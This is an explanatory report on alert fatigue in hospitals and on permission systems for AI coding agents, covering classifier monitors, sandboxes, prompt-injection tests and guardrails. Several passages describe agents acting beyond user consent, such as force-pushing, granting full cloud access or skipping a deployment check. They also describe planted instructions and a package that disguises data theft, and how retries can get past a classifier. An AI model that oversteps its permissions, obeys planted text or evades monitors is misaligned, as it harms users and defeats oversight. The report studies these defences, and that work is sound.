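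The reviewers relied partly on the reasons doctors gave, most often "will monitor", which doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient. Many recorded reasons are even less informative. In one set of records, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in three months and clicked "Clinician Reviewed" for 89% of them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3 of 22 systematic reviews reported inappropriate overrides. Nobody can therefore say with confidence what share of overrides are mistakes.

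Many alert overrides are right because the alert is wrong or doesn't matter for the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pairs of pharmacists checked 647 alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 112 wrong or poorly supported and another 430 correct in general but irrelevant to the patient. Only 105, or 16%, were both correct and relevant. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the alert also appeared for patients whose potassium was normal. The hospital had already adapted the software to its needs and switched off 12 of the 19 types of check.

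The same software also missed many problems. Of the 244 changes that pharmacists proposed on their ward rounds, 158 were unrelated to any alert.

Even real interactions rarely cause harm. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* reports 37,229 potential interactions at five Australian hospitals, of which 200 led to harm. If doctors had received a warning for each one, more than 99% of the warnings would have been unnecessary, no matter how carefully they read them.

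Doctors also seem to respond to how relevant a warning is. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when the patient had not. Doctors who dismissed warnings out of habit would not have distinguished so sharply between the two groups.

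Clinical staff spend little time on most alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 alerts, an average of less than five seconds each.

It is unclear whether the warnings help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of alert, and almost all reported better prescribing. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only studies of interaction alerts that had a control group. Across eight studies with 43,413 patients, the alerts changed prescribing modestly. The estimated odds of a harmful interaction fell by 14%, but the data are compatible with a fall of 44% or a rise of 34%, or anything in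 between. The second review is the better guide to interaction alerts because it pools controlled results instead of counting favourable studies.

### Different treatment for different tiers

Giving serious warnings a different form from trivial ones is one way to make people notice them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared past alerts for inpatients at two hospital sites that used the same checking service. One site blocked the most severe drug combinations, interrupted the doctor for the middle level and only displayed information for the mildest. At the other site, every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override it.

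Doctors at the tiered site accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other, according to *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide by one of the co-authors. Doctors at the tiered site had no way to refuse these alerts, so the 100% reflects the block rather than their judgment. At the other site, which had no block, about two thirds of the most dangerous drug combinations went ahead.

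The result for the middle level is more informative, since doctors at both sites could override those alerts. They accepted 29% at the tiered site and 11% at the other. The difference suggests that doctors were less tired of alerts when fewer interrupted them. However, doctors were not randomly assigned to the sites, which may have differed in other ways too.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change. In 2015 it replaced its own tiered system for outpatients with a commercial one in which every interaction alert interrupted the doctor and none blocked the order. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of middle-level alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system's longer list of interactions explains only part of this, because acceptance also fell for drug pairs that both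 systems flagged. Acceptance of alerts for citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (which reduces stomach acid) fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

The design of Brigham's new system probably did more damage than the number of alerts. It displayed all alerts together when the doctor was about to sign, and one click dismissed the whole batch. When the hospital removed the least important alerts in March 2016, the number of interaction alerts halved, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) likewise found only a slight rise, to 7.4%, at another hospital.

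Removing weak alerts can still help. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that, in a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software warned only about those.

### The warfarin trial

The tiered hospital blocked only combinations that its experts considered unacceptable. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested a block on warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that doctors sometimes need. They chose it because its danger is well established.

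Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, mostly doctors in training, at two Philadelphia hospitals to an alert group or a control group. In the alert group, clinicians who ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, saw a window stating that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber, as was the usual practice.

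| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered it | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired result, so the block led to roughly 85 more changed orders. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference because it excludes changes made after a later call from the pharmacist.

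The hospitals' ethics board first rejected the trial because it thought the block would obviously work and the control group would miss the benefit. It then allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored the patients. The trial began on August 9, 2006 and was due to last seven months. The monitors found four patients in the blocked group who needed one of the drugs at once and got it late, and the board stopped the trial on February 13, 2007.

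Two of the four patients had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The People's Pharmacy reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, and the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of the hospitals' patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients.

The trial is strong evidence that a block changes orders, but weak evidence on whether this one did more good than harm. There were four delays in 194 alerts, about 2%, but the main result doesn't include how many bleeds the block prevented. The trial could also count it as the desired response when a doctor gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed. A company that judges its permission system only by how many actions it stops will make the same mistake.

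### Thirty seconds to object

An exception route can also be too easy. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses software to check every outpatient prescription against fixed rules and assign each match to one of three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers all 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

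| Level | What the doctor must do | Flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The levels cover different rules, so the type of stop doesn't explain the whole difference. One revised rule on the dose of a children's nasal spray produced 3,022 flags in May, compared with two to four a month before. Doctors dropped or changed most of the prescriptions it flagged over the year. But a reminder that stops only one prescription in a hundred is little more effective than logging them.

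When a pharmacist was online, a doctor's reason for ignoring a warning went to the pharmacist for approval. If no answer came within 30 seconds, the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists missed the deadline in 295 of the 1,384 cases they received, and 221 of those prescriptions went out. If a pharmacist refused, the doctor could write another reason and proceed. Doctors did this 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went out.

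The hospital handles over 2.5 million prescriptions a year, so it has a reason to avoid queues. For the office assistant's payments, however, the better default is to hold the money and pass the request to a deputy if the employee who should approve it doesn't answer.

### Infusion pumps and the way round the library

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Most American hospitals use pumps with a drug library, a table of the usual concentrations and dose limits that the hospital sets for each drug. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the nurse sees a warning and can still confirm the dose. If it exceeds a hard limit, the nurse must enter a different dose or stop using the library.

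Hospitals can test dosing limits before using them with patients. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers turned a neonatal intensive care unit's reports of past errors into test cases and checked whether the proposed limits would have caught them. A company could test its allowlist on its past mistakes in the same way.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues at Baxter, a medical equipment company, counted how often staff reached the limits in 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020 (*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, 2026).

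| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible within the library |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change from the current rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Many of the overrides were probably correct, since nurses often raise a dose in steps until it works. The soft limits were still of some use, because nurses changed the dose after about 80,600 of the alerts. Souza and colleagues call such changes "good catches" and attribute 68% of all catches to hard limits. However, they count every hard-limit alert as a catch, without evidence that the original dose would have hurt anyone, so the 68% doesn't show how much harm the hard limits prevented.

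A nurse can also run the pump in basic mode, without the library, so no dose limit applies. Staff did this for 542,051 infusions, nearly twice the number of hard-limit alerts. That was 4% of all infusions, but the share at one institution was 27%.

Nurses sometimes bypass a smart pump's drug library because it lacks the entry they need. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that nurses ran 11–16% of infusions in basic mode, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they used. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where some departments bypassed the library 34% of the time and some limits were too strict. In six intensive care units where pharmacists and nurses could see each bypass as it happened, staff always used the library. By tracking bypasses, the hospital could add missing entries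 or relax limits, which it can't do by studying only the alerts.

### When a block is worth its cost

A hard stop prevents harm when the action is wrong and causes delay when the action is right. If p is the share of blocked actions that are wrong, h the average harm from letting one through and d the average cost of delaying a correct one, a block does more good than harm when

p × h > (1 − p) × d, or p > d / (h + d).

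In the warfarin trial, d was high because the combination was sometimes right and a delay could be dangerous. For the office assistant, suppose checking an unregistered account takes €25 of an employee's time and a fraudulent invoice costs €1,840. Blocking payments to unregistered accounts then saves money if more than 1.3% of the blocked payments, or about one in 75, are fraudulent.

For hospitals, the evidence supports using only a few hard stops, for orders that are almost never right. Each needs a fast route to someone who can authorise an exception, because some patients, like the four in Philadelphia, will still need those orders. An office can use more hard stops because delays there are less dangerous. But the formula doesn't account for what people do after a refusal. If the check on accounts is a nuisance, employees may start paying suppliers through the bank's website, just as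 nurses turn to basic mode.

For actions that don't warrant a hard stop, a more precise rule usually works better than another warning. The Erlangen software could have checked the patient's potassium before displaying its alert. Likewise, the office assistant's program can compare each invoice with its order instead of attaching "check this invoice carefully" to every one. If the program has no such fact to check and the possible harm is small, a silent log is enough.

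The company should then review a sample of blocked actions as well as overridden warnings. Ray and colleagues recommend tracking how often people respond correctly to alerts, and treating a lasting drop below an established baseline as a sign of fatigue. The override rate alone doesn't show whether people dismissed warnings out of fatigue or good judgement.

### Warning a model instead of a doctor

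These studies all measured people, so some of the findings probably don't apply when the warning goes to an agent. A model has no shift to finish and doesn't lose patience with repeated pop-ups, so the 80% override rate can't be used to estimate how often an agent would ignore a warning. Brigham's batches and single click also relied on people being in a hurry.

Other findings depend on the effort required of doctors. Shanghai's warnings stopped half the prescriptions, perhaps partly because writing a justification takes a doctor's time. As with repeat prescriptions, that effort would hardly slow an agent down. Phoning a pharmacist also inconveniences a doctor in a different way from anything a program could require of a model.

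A soft stop is still useful against an agent's honest mistakes. If the office assistant puts a customer reference in the account field, a message that the number isn't a valid account will probably lead it to correct the call. But if the agent can override the warning, a planted instruction can make it do that. An agent can also bypass a check without an attacker, as Anthropic's agent did when it skipped a deployment check. The program should refuse or escalate any action that could do serious harm.

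When harm is rare, most warnings tend to be false alarms, whether a person or an AI is acting, and escalating an AI's actions to a person brings back the problem of hurried review. If an AI assistant sends an employee 40 requests a week and 39 are fine, the employee is in the same position as a doctor who has five seconds for each alert. Nurses at Vanderbilt got used to overriding their medication cabinets in this way, and programmers who approve a coding agent's commands can get used to clicking "yes".

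## Human approval and automated review in coding agents

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users before running most commands or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most plans have started in auto mode since August 14. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI released a similar option for Codex in April. Both companies argue that constant approval requests make people careless.

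### How Claude Code sorts actions

According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Each action goes through three steps in a fixed order, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

| Step | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule set by the user or company matches it | Claude Code allows it, refuses it or asks the user, depending on the rule |
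| 2 | It only reads, or it edits a file in the project folder | It runs |
| 3 | Anything else, such as a shell command, a web request or an edit outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks it |

Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them, and no allow rule can approve deleting the user's home directory.

Edits inside the project don't need approval because programmers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. That reason doesn't apply to a folder without version control. Codex checks for version control when it starts and recommends read-only mode if it finds none.

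The classifier trusts the project folder and the online repositories connected to it when the session began. It lets the agent make read-only web requests and install packages that the project already lists. By default it blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, new access permissions and force-pushes, which overwrite a shared project's history. A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation but has to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

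Anthropic uses the term "hard denies" for stricter blocks on actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny still works only if the classifier recognises the action as a leak.

Anthropic tells Claude Code users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule. Ordinary code enforces the rule in every mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks, but it blocks only calls that match the rule as written. Telling the agent "don't push" is weaker than a deny rule because Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

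Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses anything not approved in advance. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for unattended automated scripts.

### The sandbox and reviewer in Codex

Codex relies first on its sandbox. By default the agent can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network or write elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The subfolders `.git` and `.codex` stay read-only, so the agent can't rewrite the project's history or the Codex settings stored there.

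Under the approval policy `on-request`, the agent may ask to leave the sandbox, and under `never` it must stay inside. Under a stricter policy, `untrusted`, the agent had to ask before running any command that changed anything, even inside the sandbox. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI retired `untrusted` on August 20, 2026.

A separate setting determines whether the user or a reviewer agent answers approval requests. The user answers them by default, and OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends starting that way for most tasks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls switching to the reviewer agent "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

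The reviewer sorts requests by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If a user overrules a refusal, Codex may retry that exact action once, but the reviewer checks the retry too.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewing model checks | Most actions except reads and edits in the project | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
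| Does it see tool results? | No | Yes |
| If it gives no answer | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| After repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, Codex stops the current turn |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask in the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests.

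The sandbox therefore provides most of the protection, and the reviewer never sees what happens inside it. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file in the project folder, it sends no approval request.

### How closely people read the requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the figure in August was 97%. Most requests are harmless, as with most clinical alerts, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before larger tasks, which shows they are willing to refuse. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't measure how well they notice danger.

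*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on habits, from a survey that neither company ran. It covered 203 users of coding agents in August and September. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was to require approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% of all respondents often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

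Respondents who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful either. The share was 70% among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

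Respondents who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to uncritically approve destructive commands or the reading of secrets. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas a command requires them to predict its effects.

The survey relies on self-reports, and approving a familiar action at a glance can be sensible. It also didn't cover allowlists, so some respondents may have used them to approve routine requests in advance.

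### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured attention more directly, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The measure was whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

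| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier 89.0%. If either could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone, because the two tended to miss the same ones. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because the allowed commands looked less alarming.

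Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. Part of this fall may come from a change in the mix of testers, since those who clicked through quickly would reach their fiftieth request sooner.

The study probably underestimates how careful programmers are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose. Someone whose own customer database is at risk may read more closely.

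It may also overstate how well the classifier works. The classifier compares each action with the user's request, so a dangerous command dropped into an unrelated task is easy to catch. An overeager action is harder to recognise because it grows out of the task. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, and a program that refused everything would have scored 100%.

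### Inside the two-stage classifier

The classifier's first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reads the same material, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. Since most actions pass the first stage, the slower reasoning is rarely needed. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

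| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only lift blocks, so it reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about nine of them and block some 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions. That trade-off is worthwhile for routine programming. For the office assistant's payments, the first stage alone might be better, because a miss could cost €1,840 while a false block could waste a few minutes.

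The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 actions, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes. The request sounds like permission, but the user never mentioned overwriting history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

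The classifier receives neither tool results, which may contain planted instructions, nor the agent's prose, in which the agent might falsely claim that a file belongs to it. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it, because it doesn't see tool results. OpenAI shows Codex's reviewer the tool results as well as the agent's visible messages, so that reviewer can tell the difference, but text planted in the tool results can also reach it directly.

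Anthropic has since had Claude Code give the classifier some facts without involving the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes runs, Claude Code checks whether the project has any and passes the result to the classifier. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

### Later tests

The March figures are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has also changed the rules.

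Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are more malicious than what an agent does unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

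Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, in a study that Anthropic commissioned.

| Agent and model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode, each of three recent models | 0% |
| Claude Code without safeguards, average of recent models | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

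Claude's models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, so these results are weak evidence of what the classifier adds. In Codex, the sandbox and reviewer together stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that worked with full access. The attackers had refined their text against an earlier Claude model, and both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built without either company's usual protections. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer. Although no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of such scenarios.

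In OpenAI's own synthetic tests, its reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of planted instructions that would have led to running an attacker's code or leaking data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when instructions that would have led to deletion or tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of those misses too minor to block.

From May to June, Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions from real use for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the other results but can't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. A model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

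Apart from the survey, all the evidence so far on people and on these two products comes from the companies that sell the products or from firms that Anthropic engaged. The direction of the difference is probably right, since the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain. The exact rates will differ elsewhere.

### How permission lists loosen

Users who tire of approval requests can write allow rules that stop Claude Code from asking about certain commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules such as `python:*`, which are nearly equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

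Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all users or only to those who had written rules. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote rules had in effect allowed everything. If they refer only to users with rules, about half had. Either way, lists that began as narrow exceptions often ended up with no limit.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

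People also seem to choose one level of trust and apply it to every activity. In the survey of 203 users, differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. So when individuals set permissions, they tend not to base them on risk. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents allow low-risk actions, require approval for risky ones and always block some, and that teams agree on these rules.

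OpenAI recommends correcting the sandbox first if too many ordinary actions need review, for example by adding one scratch folder to the places the agent may write. It also suggests allowing a precise command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, instead of every command that starts with `python`.

### Checking effects and sequences

Rules and classifiers mostly judge the text of a command, but the same command can have different effects depending on the files it uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs the command in a copy of the workspace. A separate model then receives a short report of the changes and decides whether to keep or discard them.

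On a benchmark of dangerous tasks, Caper let harm through in 6.7% of cases, while the best of six existing systems let it through in 14.8%. On a second benchmark, which its developers built to hide the harm inside the programs a command calls, the rates were 7.8% and 35.3%. Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless versions of the second set of tasks. These results strongly support judging actions by their effects where a trial run is possible. A system can test file changes in a copy of the workspace, but it cannot make a trial payment to a real bank account and then discard it.

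Other harms build up over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it into a shared folder and later create a public link to the folder, with each step looking routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail trained to recognise such sequences. A small neural network updates a fixed-size summary of the session after each step, so the guardrail doesn't have to reprocess the whole history. For each proposed call, it estimates the immediate danger and the signs of later harm. In training, the steps shortly before a harmful one count as warning signs, and earlier steps get less weight.

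The program keeps a long-running average *a* of those signs and an average *r* over recent steps, and combines all three into one score:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂a)(1 − w₃r).

The developers calibrate the weights *w*. With every weight at 1, *h* = 0.1, *a* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.5 give *S* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73. Several weak signals can therefore produce a high score even if the next call looks harmless. DreamGuard blocks the call if *h* alone passes one threshold and holds it if *S* passes another. Its developers set both thresholds using harmless sessions to limit false alarms.

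DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call. On long unsafe sessions, it intervened before the first harmful action 96.3% of the time. In a test with a live agent, the safety rate was 72.92% and the agent kept 90.38% of its usefulness on tasks, the best balance of safety and usefulness among the guardrails compared. But more than a quarter of cases were still unsafe, so DreamGuard can't serve as an outer boundary.

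### Fixed rules, classifiers and careful people

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval requests. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed and wants independent confirmation of its results against planted instructions. He describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The command looks like an ordinary setup step to a reviewer, but the download program steals the user's data. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

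Caper's second benchmark supports his concern, since the six existing systems did badly when harm was hidden inside a program. A sandbox without network access would prevent this theft whether or not anyone recognised the program as malicious. A fixed limit also handles retries better, because a deny rule refuses a matching command every time, whereas an attacker who keeps trying may get a command past a classifier. If each command had a 7% chance of passing the classifier, the chance of at least one passing would be 20% after three attempts and 77% after twenty. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a classifier tends to give similar commands similar answers.

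Anthropic replies, in effect, that people don't keep their lists narrow. Its figures on settings make this persuasive for lists that programmers maintain themselves, because the programmer who is interrupted can also loosen the rule, usually in the middle of other work. The figures are weaker evidence against a list that an administrator controls and employees can't change. They aren't evidence against limits on the network or on credentials, which don't require anyone to predict every useful command.

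Fixed rules also can't express some limits. Many programmers write their security rules as plain instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example "never commit secrets", which no permission pattern can enforce because it depends on a file's content. A classifier can try to enforce such limits. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent was about to grant full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected that this didn't match the request. A rule that checked only the command would have missed it.

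In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people check changes to it themselves. Its study of testers is consistent with this advice, because it measured people clicking through a stream of routine requests. None of the studies here measured whether careful review works. A company that relies on careful review should at least keep the requests rare and show the reviewer what will change. Claude Code partly does the first by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks, when the classifier has already flagged the session as suspicious.

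Current systems use all three. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in the sandbox. It allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and sends unfamiliar ones for approval. The automatic reviewer handles the requests it is eligible to answer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, lets agents edit files freely in the user's workflow and data folders but requires approval before they write anywhere else in the home directory, where a change could alter their own permissions. By default, it also requires approval before any job is submitted, even if the user has turned off requests for routine commands.

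The office assistant's company could likewise keep its fixed rules for payments, have an employee approve unusually large ones, and let a classifier check outgoing emails.

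## Harm done through permitted actions

A hotel chain emails the office assistant's company to ask why it is being charged more. The assistant opens the confidential list of what each customer pays, as it does when it prepares quotes. It replies that the chain still pays less than a rival, and gives the rival's price. The allowlist permits both reading the price list and replying to registered customers, but together these actions disclose one customer's terms to another, even though no attacker was involved.

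As with reading the whole customer file, the harm comes from the combination of actions, which a list of single actions can't express. Harm can also come from the order of actions. For example, deleting an old record is harmful if the company hasn't archived it yet. A single argument to an action can also cause harm. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a web page that is safe for an agent to summarise but dangerous if an instruction in it determines who receives an email.

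If the company also listed forbidden combinations, that list would be a denylist and would permit any harmful combination the company left out. The company would have many to consider, since the eleven actions sorted earlier already form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three.

### What a monitor can enforce

Reference monitors and allowlist checkers enforce a policy by watching a program's steps and stopping it before a violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

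In symbols, let σ be a run of the program, σ[..i] its first i steps, and Γ the set of acceptable runs. Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ,

there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is outside Γ, for every continuation τ.

"Never pay an unregistered account" is a safety property, because no later step makes the run acceptable once the money has gone. Rules about sequences can qualify too, as long as the monitor remembers what has happened. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading files, which needs a memory of only two states:

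| State | Agent reads a file | Agent sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change state | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse |

Applied to the price list, this rule would have stopped the reply to the hotel chain. It would also have stopped the assistant from sending any other email for the rest of the session, even one to a colleague about prices.

Some reasonable policies are not safety properties. "Every supplier eventually gets paid" isn't one, because however late a payment is, the assistant might still make it tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop actions still can't make the assistant pay. Under the theorem, monitors can enforce only safety properties, and Schneider notes that they can't enforce all of them.

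A monitor also can't enforce secrecy in the strict sense. Suppose the assistant tells the hotel chain, "We can't go any lower." The email reveals something about a rival if the assistant writes this only when that rival pays more, but it reveals nothing if the assistant would have written it whatever the price list contained. The monitor can't tell these cases apart because it observes only the run that took place. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there is none. They therefore block some harmless actions, which is one reason the defences described below fail some tasks.

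Schneider's theorem does not cover monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the program, and later researchers proved that these can enforce some policies beyond safety. It also does not cover checkers that analyse the agent's whole plan before the agent acts, which have information that Schneider's monitors lack.

### Tools that can do almost anything

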